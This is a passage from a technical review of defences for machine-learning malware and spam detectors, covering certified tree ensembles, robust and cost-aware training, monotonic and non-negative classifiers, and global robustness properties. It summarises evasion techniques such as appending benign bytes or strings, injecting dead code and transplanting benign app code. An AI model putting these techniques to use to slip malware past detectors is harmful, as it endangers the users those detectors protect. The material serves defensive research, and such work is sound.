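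Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues also ran one of the few tests on malware. They used the REWEMA dataset, which has 6,271 files, half of them malicious, with 630 features each. The table gives results for 101 trees with up to six levels of splits, under L∞.

| Largest change per feature | Ordinary forest: clean accuracy | Ordinary forest: certified accuracy | Large-spread: clean accuracy | Large-spread: certified accuracy |
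|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98% | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| 0.010 | 98% | 86% | 89% | 88% |
| 0.015 | 98% | 78% | 88% | 88% |

These figures are weak evidence for using large-spread ensembles on malware. At the smallest radius, certified accuracy rises by one point while the error rate on unmodified files rises from 2 to 11 per cent. An ordinary forest of only 25 shallower trees also has a clean accuracy of 88 per cent. Verification didn't require the restriction either, since SILVA determined the ordinary forest's certified accuracy, to the precision shown, with a limit of one second per file.

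The certified edits are also very small. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues found that the large-spread forest relied less on numerical features and more on categorical ones, which small changes rarely push across a threshold. A radius of 0.015 excludes any change to a yes-or-no feature coded as 0 or 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adds something that such a feature records.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) provides L0 certificates, which cover such changes. Boosted trees add up scores instead of voting, so an attack on one tree may need only a small perturbation but barely lower the total, while an attack on another needs a larger perturbation and lowers it a lot. Under L∞ this doesn't matter, because attacking more trees doesn't require a larger perturbation. The verifier takes the worst reachable leaf of each tree and adds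 up the scores. The layered method uses the same sum as a crude bound, but here it is exact because the attacks never conflict.

Under L0, the attacker must divide a budget of k features among the trees, which is again a knapsack problem. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles, but manageable when k is small. Their algorithm goes through the trees one at a time and records the most damage possible for each budget from 0 to k. For 500 web-spam inputs, the algorithm took 2 seconds, compared with 902 seconds for the integer program on an ordinary ensemble of the same size.

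The L0 version restricts the ensemble much more. An L0 attacker can change a feature by any amount and cross all of its thresholds, so no two trees may share a feature. Even so, clean accuracy on web spam fell only from 99 to 96 per cent, and certified accuracy was 91 per cent against one changed feature and 79 per cent against three. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues didn't test the boosted version on malware.

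### Smoothing without sampling

Smoothing can also provide certificates for trees. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) smooth a stump ensemble by adding random noise to the numerical features. They can calculate the vote exactly, so the certificate is deterministic, as it is for chunk voting.

Suppose the three-stump detector is given the file with x1 = 6 and x2 = 12, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 is added to each feature. Then x1 has a 30.9 per cent chance of being below 5, a 53.3 per cent chance of being between 5 and 8, and a 15.9 per cent chance of being above 8. The chance that x2 is below 10 is also 15.9 per cent. Because the noise on the two features is independent, multiplying these probabilities gives the exact chance of each of the six possible scores. The score is positive whenever x1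 is at least 5, so the malicious share of the vote is 69.1 per cent.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's formula turns this share into an L2 radius by multiplying the standard deviation by the point below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability. Here the radius is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is exactly the distance from x1 to the threshold at 5.

With hundreds of features, there are too many combinations to list, so Horváth and colleagues round the stump scores to a grid, typically of 100 values, and add one feature at a time, keeping only the probability of each running total. Certifying about 2,000 digit images with more than 500 stumps took a total of 1.2 seconds. At an L2 radius of 0.8, certified accuracy was 89.6 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent for Wang, Zhang and colleagues' method.

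The exact calculation requires each feature to contribute separately, so it doesn't extend to arbitrary ensembles of deeper trees. Horváth and colleagues consider this a minor limitation, since earlier work had found deeper trees easier to evade. The limitation could matter more for malware, because a sum of stumps can't give extra weight to a suspicious combination of features.

Categorical features get no noise. The verifier instead assumes that the attacker changes up to a set number of them in the most damaging way, and adjusts the score to match. On a credit dataset with seven categorical features, certified accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, was 74.1 per cent when the attacker could change nothing, 52.7 per cent with one categorical change and 13.6 per cent with three. Hidost's PDF features are all binary, so the certificate for a stump detector that used them would depend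 entirely on this worst-case calculation.

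## How are tree ensembles trained to have larger verified margins?

A file's margin is the distance from its features to the nearest input that gets a different verdict. A verifier can measure this margin for a tree ensemble, but ordinary training does nothing to enlarge it. Ordinary training places each split where it best separates the training files, even if many of them lie right next to the threshold. Robust training chooses splits by also considering which files an attacker could push across the threshold.

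### Six files and one feature

Training builds a tree from the top down. At each node, it tries every feature and every threshold between neighbouring values, scores the two groups that result and keeps the best split. A common score is the average Gini impurity of the two groups, weighted by size, where lower is better. If a share p of a group is malicious, its Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 for a group of one class and 0.5 for an even mix.

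In a made-up example, a feature has the values 1, 2 and 9 for three benign files and 10, 13 and 14 for three malicious ones, and an attacker can change any value by up to 2.

| Threshold | Files that can cross it | Impurity without an attack | Worst impurity under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 5.5 | none | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9.5 | 9 and 10 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 11.5 | 10 and 13 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
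| 13.5 | 13 and 14 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training chooses the threshold 9.5, which separates the classes perfectly. But the attacker can lower the malicious file at 10 to 8 and raise the benign file at 9 to 11, which makes two of the six verdicts wrong. Robust training compares the last column instead and chooses 5.5, which no file can cross. However, the benign file at 9 now falls on the malicious side and causes a false alarm even without an attack.

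### Estimating the worst case

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, proposed choosing the split with the best worst-case score. This score is hard to compute because m files close enough to a threshold to cross it can be distributed in 2^m ways, and training has to consider every candidate threshold at every node. For boosted trees, they therefore check only four cases: no files move, all the movable files go left, all go right, or all switch sides.

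These four cases can miss the worst one. Suppose two benign files lie safely to the left of a threshold and two malicious files safely to the right, while one more file of each class lies just left of the threshold. All four cases give an impurity of 0.25, but if only the benign file near the threshold crosses it, the impurity is 0.44.

*Treant* (2019) criticises the heuristic for this reason and points out a second flaw. After choosing a split, training has to put each movable file in one of the two branches, and later splits may make the other branch more useful to the attacker. Treant avoids the first problem by choosing the leaf scores and the attack together. For leaf scores a (left) and b (right), it minimises

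Σ ℓ(a, y) over files that stay left + Σ ℓ(b, y) over files that stay right + Σ max(ℓ(a, y), ℓ(b, y)) over movable files,

where y is a file's label and ℓ is the loss. Once a and b are fixed, each movable file has its own worst side, so there is no need to list combinations. To deal with the second problem, Treant passes constraints down the tree so that later splits can't make a different route better for the attacker. The method is slow, however. In the 2025 comparison *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, it took 2,905 seconds on a dataset of 351 examples. GROOT, a method that Vos and Verwer describe in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), took about half a second. GROOT computes the worst-case Gini impurity of each split directly from the numbers of movable files in each class.

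Despite its gaps, the four-case heuristic enlarged margins in the original experiments. On the five datasets that the exact integer program could handle, the average L∞ distance to the nearest evasion grew by a factor of 1.2 to 4.9. For images of the digits 2 and 6, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the distance rose from 0.064 to 0.315, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.8 to 99.7 per cent. On a set of RNA sequences, the distance grew by a factor of 1.6, and clean accuracy fell from 96.5 to 88.0 per cent.

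A simpler defence is to retrain the ensemble on successful evasions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain that this works poorly for boosted trees because evasions found in a later round affect only the trees not yet trained, so the vulnerable early trees stay in the ensemble. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) still uses this approach, retraining tree ensembles with altered copies equal to a quarter of the training data. On phishing data, this made a boosted ensemble about as resistant to the same attack as an ordinary random forest, but it does not prove robustness to other attacks.

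### Training against a provable bound

Robust splitting considers one split at a time, whereas Andriushchenko and Hein train the whole ensemble against its own certificate. Their bound, G, is the sum of every tree's worst reachable score, signed so that a positive G proves the verdict is correct and stays correct.

Each training file contributes a loss of exp(−G). If a new tree adds at least g to the file's total in the worst case, the loss becomes at most

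exp(−G) · exp(−g).

The first factor is the file's weight when the new tree is fitted. A file with G = −1 weighs 20 times as much as one with G = 2, so each new tree concentrates on files that are not certified or only narrowly certified. For the six files above, an empty ensemble has a total worst-case loss of 6. Adding a single split with the best leaf scores reduces it to 5.66 with a threshold of 9.5 and to 3.46 with a threshold of 5.5, so this method also moves the threshold.

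After building each tree, the algorithm prunes branches until the bound on the training loss is lower than before. Every new tree therefore improves the guarantee on the training files, whereas a tree built with the four-case heuristic may not. The main drawback is training time, which in the worst case grows with the square of the number of training files, while the time for ordinary boosting grows only slightly faster than linearly.

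The table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent, for boosted trees with up to four levels of splits. An exact solver computed the certified figures.

| Dataset (L∞ radius) | Ordinary training | Robust splitting | Provable bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (0.3) | 99.3 / 19.0 | 99.3 / 86.9 | 99.3 / 93.4 |
| Diabetes (0.05) | 77.3 / 44.8 | 77.9 / 59.7 | 72.7 / 64.3 |
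| RNA sequences (0.025) | 96.6 / 62.4 | 89.8 / 75.8 | 93.1 / 78.7 |
| Digits 2 and 6 (0.3) | 99.6 / 10.4 | 99.5 / 93.1 | 99.3 / 96.2 |

Training on the fast bound also makes it tighter. For the ordinary digit ensemble, the bound certifies no images, while the slow exact solver certifies 10.4 per cent. For the ensemble trained on the bound, the figures are 95.9 and 96.2 per cent, so a defender can do without the slow solver.

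The 2025 comparison supports this ranking for boosted trees. On a payment-fraud dataset, provable boosting had a certified accuracy of 78 per cent at a radius of 0.00015, compared with 41 per cent for boosted trees with robust splitting. Provable boosting took 47 minutes to train, while a GROOT random forest reached 76 per cent after 2.5 seconds. But GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, which can offset much of the time saved in training.

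### Giving each edit a price

These experiments mostly let the attacker change every feature by up to the same amount, up or down. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019; published at USENIX Security 2021) replaces this uniform limit with an analyst's estimate of what each change costs the attacker. Several of these researchers also developed the PDF classifier trained on subtree properties.

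An analyst assigns each feature two cost categories, one for lowering it and one for raising it. The categories are negligible, low, medium and high. The analyst considers what the attacker would have to buy, whether the change would weaken the attack and whether it would attract attention. The case study concerns spam links on Twitter, and four of its 25 features show how the costs differ by direction:

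| Feature | Cost to lower | Cost to raise |
|---|---|---|
| Geographical distance covered by a link's redirections | high | negligible |
| Domains per server hosting the final page | high | negligible |
| Servers per final page | low | high |
| Tweets sent by the account | negligible | medium |

For example, spammers often redirect links through hijacked computers and have little control over where those computers are. To use more servers per final page, they would have to rent more machines from hosts that tolerate crime.

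Each category then gets a limit, given as a share of the feature's largest value. One of the best models, M2, allows changes of 12 per cent at negligible cost, 6 at low cost, 3 at medium cost and none at high cost. If feature j can fall by l_j and rise by h_j, an example with the value x_j can move anywhere in the interval

[x_j − l_j, x_j + h_j].

Together, the intervals for all features form a box around the example. For a candidate threshold η on feature j, the examples that might cross it are those with values between η − h_j and η + l_j. The algorithm takes these one at a time and puts each on the side that makes the split worse. This finds the true worst case in the example where the four-case heuristic failed. Across four benchmark datasets, it found a worse case than the earlier heuristics for 88 to nearly 100 per cent of the splits, but a milder one for up to 9 per cent, so it isn't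 exact either.

The method can also set different limits for malicious and benign examples. Suppose the attacker in the six-file example can only raise the feature's value, and benign files don't change. Malicious files then can't cross the threshold of 9.5 from right to left, so robust training keeps that threshold and avoids the false alarm that the uniform limit caused at 5.5.

### What the spam experiment found

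The dataset has about 187,000 malicious tweets and 236,000 benign ones, and 30 per cent of them form the test set. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained boosted ensembles with 19 different boxes and compared them with an ordinary ensemble and three trained by robust splitting under a uniform limit. To measure robustness, they used the integer program to find the evasion with the smallest sum of feature changes, each weighted by its cost. The table uses the first of their four cost scales, which weights changes by 1 in the negligible category, 2 in the low and 4 in the medium, and rules out high-cost changes.

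| Training | Clean accuracy | False-positive rate | Average cost of the cheapest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Uniform limit of 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Uniform limit of 0.05 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 |
| Uniform limit of 0.10 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware, M2 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, M6 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 |
| Cost-aware, M5 | 93.85% | 9.62% | 0.034 |

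The paper's headline result is that M2 costs 10.6 times as much to evade as the ordinary ensemble. The ensembles with uniform limits of 0.05 and 0.10 cost more to evade than every cost-aware ensemble, including M2, on all four price scales. But cost-aware training causes fewer false alarms for a similar gain. M6 is harder to evade than the ensemble with a uniform limit of 0.03 and flags less than half as many benign tweets, though its false-positive rate is still three times that of the ordinary ensemble.

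A cost of 0.106 is also small in absolute terms. On average, an attacker could evade M2 at the same cost as moving one negligible-cost feature by about 11 per cent of its range. The comparison with ordinary training is also imperfect, because the ordinary ensemble had 30 trees with up to 8 levels of splits and the others had 150 trees with up to 24. Some examples may have almost no margin, which an average doesn't show.

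M5 belongs to the same family as M2 but was trained against a box more than twice as large. It is much easier to evade than M2 and has more than twice the false-positive rate. When the box is too large, so many examples can cross each threshold that few useful splits remain. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that a defender has to try several box sizes.

### Does a uniform distance suit malware?

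The experiments by Andriushchenko and Hein, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, and by Chen, Wang and colleagues did not use malware files. The 2025 comparison includes the MS Malware Prediction dataset, but its rows describe Windows computers, and the task is to predict which of them malware will infect. At a radius of 0.007, certified accuracy on this dataset was 41 per cent for an ordinary random forest, 58 per cent for GROOT and 60 per cent for provable boosting. No method had a clean accuracy above 60 per cent, so the result is weak evidence of how a useful detector would perform. Calzavara and colleagues did use features of real malware, but their large-spread forests don't rely on robust splits. The evidence for using robust splits in malware detection therefore comes mainly from spam, fraud and general benchmarks.

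A uniform distance is likely to fit malware poorly because some changes are easier to make than others. Gimenez and colleagues note that off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a Windows program automatically, while removing a statically imported function requires the source code, which someone who rents malware may not have. On Android, *REPLICANT* (2026) describes attacks that transplant code from benign apps. These attacks only add features, so a yes-or-no feature can change from 0 to 1 but not back. A uniform limit below 1 rules out these easy additions, while a limit of 1 also allows the more difficult removals.

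A cost-aware box can express the difference by letting such a feature rise by 1 but not fall. Robust training would then avoid any split that treats the feature as a sign of a benign file, since an attacker could add it to any malicious file. Taken to its limit, this approach leads to monotonic classifiers. But it isn't always clear which direction is easier for an attacker. EMBER's features include the frequencies of characters in readable text, and Gimenez and colleagues point out that an attacker can lower one character's share by adding text made of others. The box for such a feature has to be wide in both directions, even though the attacker only adds content.

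How easily attackers can change features can also limit a tree ensemble's robustness, whichever splits it uses. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) assigned costs to changes in 30 website features according to how long they take. Changes that take less than a day have a cost of 1 or 2, and those that take weeks or months have a cost of 4 or 8. The median cost of evasion was 2 for all four detectors tested, three of them tree ensembles, and three features accounted for 82 to 96 per cent of the edits. Restricting the detectors to eight features, most of them slow to change, lowered the best detector's accuracy from 96.5 to 90.4 per cent but left the median at 2, because the site's HTTPS status was still included and is quick to change.

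Allagan and colleagues infer that the choice of features matters more than the type of model. They prove that if the lowest-cost edit evades a detector on at least half of the phishing sites it catches, the median evasion cost can't exceed the cost of that edit. This follows from the definition of a median, and it doesn't show that every detector must be so easy to evade. All four of their detectors had ordinary training, whereas robust training aims to reduce the number of sites for which one low-cost edit is enough.

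## What follows if added content can never make a file look more benign?

A cost-aware box can let an attacker raise a feature further than lower it. Monotonic classifiers deal with the extreme case, in which the attacker can raise features without limit but can't lower them at all. Write x ≤ x′ if every feature is at least as large in x′ as in x. A score f is monotonic if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

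Suppose the detector flags a file with feature vector x because f(x) reaches the threshold τ, and the attacker's edits only raise feature values, so the edited file's vector x′ satisfies x ≤ x′. Then f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ τ, and the detector flags the edited file too.

This proof holds for a monotonic classifier no matter how much content the attacker adds. By comparison, RS-Del's certificates end at 138 bytes with its best-known settings, and chunk voting covered 896,512 appended bytes in the 1 MiB example. The monotonic classifier's guarantee is also global, and the detector needs no sampling or search to provide it.

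A monotonic detector may have almost no protection against attacks that remove content. The three-stump detector used earlier to explain verification is monotonic because each stump gives a higher score above its threshold than below it. No increase in x1 or x2 can lower the example file's score of 0.9, but reducing x1 from 6 to just under 5 lowers it to −0.1. A monotonic classifier must also flag every benign program whose feature values are all at least as high as those of some flagged malicious file.

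### Features that only rise

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) trained monotonic boosted trees on VirusTotal's reports on 1.1 million programs. The reports combine static information with behaviour recorded in a sandbox. They used XGBoost, which can enforce monotonicity. When it splits a node, it sets an upper limit on the scores for lower feature values and a lower limit on the scores for higher values, and applies these limits to later splits. Each tree's score therefore never falls as a feature value rises, and neither does the sum of the trees' scores.

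The constraint does little good if an attacker can easily lower the feature values. Incer and colleagues examined 13 feature categories and kept all or part of eight, about 100,000 of 200,000 features, though they first had to redefine some of them.

| What the original feature records | What an attacker can easily do | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a program imports a library | Add imports, or load the same library in another way | Combine both ways of loading into one feature |
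| How many files it opens | Open more files | Use yes-or-no features such as "at least 32" |
| Which packer compressed it | Switch to another packer | Use one feature for any packer |
| Whether a trusted company signed it | Remove the signature | Reverse the feature, so that 1 means "not signed" |
| Which sequences of Windows functions it calls | Break up a sequence with extra calls | Leave the feature out |
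| Which internet addresses it contacts | Change the address | Leave the feature out |

Added text can lower a proportion even where it can't lower the corresponding count, so proportions don't work as features in a detector with this guarantee. Gimenez and colleagues therefore advise against using the character histograms in EMBER's feature set.

The signature feature also depends on the assumption that attackers can't get a trusted signature for their malware. Incer and colleagues limited the list of trusted signers to well-known companies that had signed at least 100 benign programs in their data and no malicious ones. Microsoft describes malware families that carry trusted certificates, some of which attackers obtained by impersonating registered businesses. The monotonic models in its Defender antivirus, first deployed in late 2018, don't use certificates. They catch less malware overall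 than the ordinary models they run alongside, but one of them protects about 200,000 devices a month from malware that the other models miss.

Incer and colleagues also combined the monotonic detector with an unrestricted one, because the monotonic detector's detection rate alone was about 13 percentage points lower. The combination flags a file if either detector does. In one test it caught 73 per cent of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1.1 per cent. The monotonic detector accounted for 56 of those 73 percentage points, and adding content to the files it flagged cannot make them evade the combination. An attacker may still be able to evade detection on the other 17 per cent of the malware by adding content.

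### Non-negative weights

The simplest monotonic classifier is a weighted sum with no negative weights. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, begin with a detector that flags a file if

w·x ≥ |b|,

where x lists the features, w their weights and b is a negative constant. Training sets any weight that becomes negative back to zero. Features typical of benign files therefore end up with no weight, although they still influence the choice of b.

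In a neural network, the constraint has to apply to every layer between the features and the score. Non-negative weights in the final layer aren't enough, because an earlier layer could compute something like ReLU(1 − x), which falls as x rises.

Fleshman and colleagues applied the constraint to MalConv, the raw-byte network, and tested it with a white-box attack that appends a block of bytes. On 1,000 malicious files, the attack evaded ordinary MalConv 95.4 per cent of the time and the non-negative version 0.6 per cent of the time. They had expected no evasions, and traced the few that occurred to the padding that MalConv adds to bring every file to the same length. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average and so had more padding, which the network learned to treat as a slight sign of malware. Appended bytes replaced some of the padding and lowered the score, and random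 bytes did so just as well. Fixing the padding's numerical representation at zero would prevent this.

A second detector records which six-byte sequences occur in a file. Adding the 41 sequences most typical of benign files always evaded the ordinary version but never evaded the non-negative version.

MalConv's guarantee is narrower than this detector's. Its first layer turns each byte into eight learned numbers, and replacing one byte value with another can lower some of them. Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2021), in *Mal2GCN*, conclude that this layer prevents MalConv from being monotonic even with non-negative weights. They are right about edits that change existing bytes, but appended content creates new windows of bytes. MalConv keeps only each filter's strongest response, so a new window can't reduce the maximum. If padding has no effect and the original windows stay the same,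 non-negative weights in the later layers guarantee that the score won't fall. The guarantee doesn't cover content inserted near the start, which can shift every later byte within the windows, or recompiling, which can change most of a program's bytes.

Kargarnovin and colleagues took the source code of one malicious program, inserted benign-looking code that never runs, and compiled 2,000 variants. Non-negative MalConv missed 99.92 per cent of them, compared with 92.85 per cent for ordinary MalConv. These percentages may not hold for other malware, because all the variants came from the same program.

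Their own detector, Mal2GCN, represents a program as a graph of functions that call one another, and counts how often each function uses any of 500 library calls and 500 text strings. With all weights constrained to be non-negative, it caught all 2,000 variants. It caught 40.05 per cent without the constraint, and only 8.55 per cent when the constraint applied to just the final classifier.

The accompanying proof treats the call graph as fixed. Mal2GCN averages over a program's functions, so adding functions can lower the result. If a quantity is 0.8 in each of ten functions, adding ten functions where it is 0 lowers the average to 0.4. The guarantee therefore covers code added inside existing functions, as long as the calls between functions stay the same. Taking the maximum over functions instead would remove the problem with the average. *More Is Never Less* (2026) describes a more recent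 detector, MALSETS, which also works on collections that can grow, such as the text strings in a file. MALSETS uses a monotonic final stage to resist additions.

### Why two outputs undo the constraint

Many networks end with two outputs, a malicious score and a benign score, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities. Let h be the list of values entering the last layer, w_m and w_b the two sets of weights, and c_m and c_b the constants. The network flags a file if

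(w_m − w_b)·h + c_m − c_b ≥ 0.

The malicious weights w_m and the benign weights w_b can all be non-negative while their difference, w_m − w_b, has negative entries. If w_m = (2, 0) and w_b = (0, 3), the weighted part of the score difference is 2h1 − 3h2, so content that raises h2 makes the file look more benign. Fleshman and colleagues cite a 2015 proof by Chorowski and Zurada that any non-negative network trained with softmax has an equivalent unconstrained form. For this reason, the non-negative version of MalConv needs a single output.

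This may explain a well-known failure. In Elastic's 2019 *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, participants tried to evade three public detectors, including a non-negative MalConv that the organisers described as identical in structure to the ordinary one. *Shallow Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the ordinary MalConv had a softmax output for each class, and that appending 10,000 or more text strings from benign programs significantly affected all three detectors. If the non-negative version also had two outputs, it wasn't monotonic, and its failure is weak evidence about networks with one output.

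Even with one output, non-negative weights can be more restrictive than monotonicity requires. Suppose a detector should flag a file only if two counts are both above 10. It should pass files with counts of (0, 30) and (30, 0) but flag their midpoint, (15, 15). A ReLU network with non-negative weights can't do this, because its score at a midpoint is never higher than the average of its scores at the two endpoints. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) shows that networks with at least four layers can approximate any monotonic function if the layers alternate between two activation functions that level off in opposite directions.

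Yes-or-no features avoid this limitation because one ReLU neuron can detect when a given combination of features is present, and a sum of such neurons can express any monotonic rule. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) accordingly describes training with non-negative weights on such features as learning a monotonic Boolean function.

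Monotonicity is also useful when a detector monitors a program as it runs. The detectors in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* read an execution log, and each new line can only raise the score. Later harmless activity therefore cannot reverse a malicious verdict.

### Ordering programs by what an attacker can do

Gimenez and colleagues define monotonicity on programs instead of features. They write P ≤ P′ if some series of transformations available to the attacker turns P into P′. Many pairs are unordered because neither program can be turned into the other. If each can be turned into the other, a robust detector has to give both the same verdict.

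Let φ be the procedure that extracts features from a program. Their first theorem states that a detector is robust against M if no transformation in M lowers any feature and the classifier f is monotonic. The proof adds a step to the earlier one. If P ≤ P′, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and therefore f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)). Only the first condition depends on assumptions about the attacker.

To satisfy this condition, Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features by hand. They include the number of sections, the number of statically imported functions, the total entropy of a section, and signs that someone has removed a signature or altered the DOS part of the header. Entropy measures how unpredictable the bytes are. An attacker can lower the average entropy per byte by adding zeros, but adding bytes can't lower the total, if "total" means the average multiplied by the length.

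The threat model assumes an attacker without the malware's source code, because source access would make it easier to remove imported functions. M also has to exclude packing, because a packer can hide most of a program's imports and so lower the count.

### Does every robust detector have this form?

A second theorem goes in the opposite direction. For any robust detector, there is a further processing step g such that a monotonic classifier on the features g(φ(P)) gives the same results. Gimenez and colleagues conclude that with suitable features, a monotonic detector can perform as well as any robust one.

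The theorem is true, but it is weaker than this suggests. Any detector can be factored this way by letting g be its score and having the classifier pass that score on unchanged, which is a monotonic operation. This includes detectors that an attacker can easily evade, so the factorisation alone is no evidence of robustness.

The connection also requires that g's output never decrease when the attacker transforms a file. The published proof assumes that robustness ensures this, but by the paper's definition a robust detector only has to keep flagging the file, so its score may drop from 0.9 to 0.6 if the threshold is 0.5. The proof works if g is the detector's verdict, coded as 0 or 1, because a robust detector's verdict never changes from 1 to 0 under M.

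Every robust detector can therefore be written as a monotonic classifier whose only feature is the detector's own verdict, so requiring monotonicity excludes no robust set of verdicts in principle. But the theorem doesn't help find such a feature, because computing it requires a detector that is already robust.

### Learning the features from attacks

ERDALT, also by Gimenez and colleagues, tries to find suitable features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace calls to one Windows function with calls to an equivalent one. Each replacement lowers the first function's count by 1 and raises the second's by 1, so the first count isn't monotonic. The sum of the two counts doesn't change, so a monotonic classifier can safely use it.

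For a transformation T, the perturbation vector is the change it makes to the features, δ = φ(T(P)) − φ(P). In the example, δ = (−1, 1). ERDALT starts with a linear layer L that has no constant term, and training penalises it whenever L(δ) is negative for a known δ. A monotonic network then classifies the output of L. If an attacker applies n transformations with perturbation vectors δ1 to δn, linearity gives

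L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ1) + … + L(δn) ≥ 0.

The input to the monotonic network never falls, so its score doesn't either, whatever the number of transformations.

This is a proof only if the set of possible perturbation vectors is finite and training includes all of them. EMBER's features don't meet this condition, because the same edit produces different vectors in different files. For example, if the letter e makes up 20 per cent of a text, adding 1,000 other letters lowers its share by 10 points in a text of 1,000 characters, but by less than 2 points in one of 10,000. A penalty also discourages negative values without ruling them out, so someone has to check after training that none remain. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust, not certified.

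They trained their detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign programs. The defences that learn from attacks also trained on 1,033 altered malicious files. The researchers then ran eight black-box attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The table gives the share of these files that the detector still caught under all eight attacks. Its third column gives the AUC, which is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one.

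| Detector | Features | AUC | Files that no attack got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary network | 40 hand-chosen | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotonic network | 40 hand-chosen | 69.0% | 100% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 40 hand-chosen | 76.2% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 hand-chosen | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
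| Random forest | EMBER features that never fell | 95.2% | 100% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | EMBER features that never fell | 86.7% | 100% |

On the full EMBER feature set, the monotonic network was easier to evade than the ordinary one. The theorem requires both the classifier and its features to be monotonic, and only some EMBER features are. On the 40 hand-chosen features, the attacks didn't evade the ordinary network either. However, zero evasions in 200 files is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, and stronger attacks might succeed more often. Only the monotonic detectors on these 40 features have a guarantee, and their AUC is much lower.

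ERDALT did not perform best in its own experiment. The last two rows use a simpler method, which keeps only the EMBER features that never decreased in the 1,033 altered files. A random forest on those features had a higher AUC than ERDALT and no evasions, though again no proof. Boosted trees trained on the altered files had an AUC of 97.6 per cent and resisted the attacks on about 95 per cent of the files, within a file or two of ERDALT's result. Combining ERDALT with such training stopped every attack but reduced its AUC to 85.5 per cent.

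ERDALT's linear layer alone raised the share of files that withstood every attack from 82 to 91 per cent, and adding the monotonic constraint raised it to 96 per cent. The failures in the remaining 4 per cent are consistent with the limits of the proof, since ERDALT still used most of the EMBER features that the simpler method discards, including combinations of byte and string features whose changes depend on the file.

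## Which other properties can be verified for all inputs at once?

Monotonicity protects a detector only where features are hard for attackers to lower, and many features are easy to both raise and lower. For example, spam accounts on Twitter put links in a large share of their tweets, but a spammer can reduce that share by posting more tweets without links. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen et al.) defines four more global properties for such cases and trains classifiers that provably have them. The experiments cover spam accounts, spam links and web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency, not executables or PDFs.

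### Why certificates on test files don't cover new malware

Certified accuracy depends on the test set, and malware keeps changing. A defender can run a certification procedure such as RS-Del's on each new file but can't know in advance how often it will succeed. An attacker can also look for malware on which it fails.

A global property covers every pair of possible inputs, so it still holds when the files change. But it only limits what an attacker can achieve by editing a file. If the detector already classifies a new malware family as benign, the attacker doesn't need any edits and the property doesn't help.

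The limit described earlier for single-byte edits also applies to real-valued features. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that a classifier can withstand every small change only if it gives every input the same verdict. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) lets the network abstain near the boundary between classes. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) considers only inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. Chen's team uses a similar confidence condition for some properties and limits how far the score can move for others.

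### Four properties besides monotonicity

F(x) is the classifier's score, and the classifier flags x if F(x) is at least 0. The function g converts a score into a probability that x is malicious. Each statement below has to hold for all inputs x and x′.

Stability limits the effect of a single feature j:

if x and x′ differ only in feature j, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c.

Stability is meant for an attacker who can easily set one feature, such as the share of tweets with links, to any value. In the three-stump detector used earlier, x2 contributes either −0.3 or 0.5 to the score, so it is stable with c = 0.8. x1 contributes between −0.6 and 0.9, so it is stable only with c = 1.5. The property holds for all inputs, including the intermediate steps of a longer attack, so changing three features that are each stable with constant c can move the score by at most 3c.

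High confidence concerns a whole set J of low-cost features, meaning those that attackers can change without much time, effort or money:

if x and x′ agree outside J and g(F(x)) ≥ δ, then F(x′) ≥ 0.

With δ = 0.98, an attacker whose page gets a malicious probability of at least 98 per cent can't evade the classifier by changing only low-cost features. In the detector for mining pages, J contains one feature, which records whether the page uses a hash function from a list of known ones. The property holds if changes within J never lower the score by more than g⁻¹(δ), which is a stricter condition. If g is the usual logistic function, g⁻¹(0.98) is 3.89.

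Redundancy divides the low-cost features into groups J1 to JM, and requires for every group Jm:

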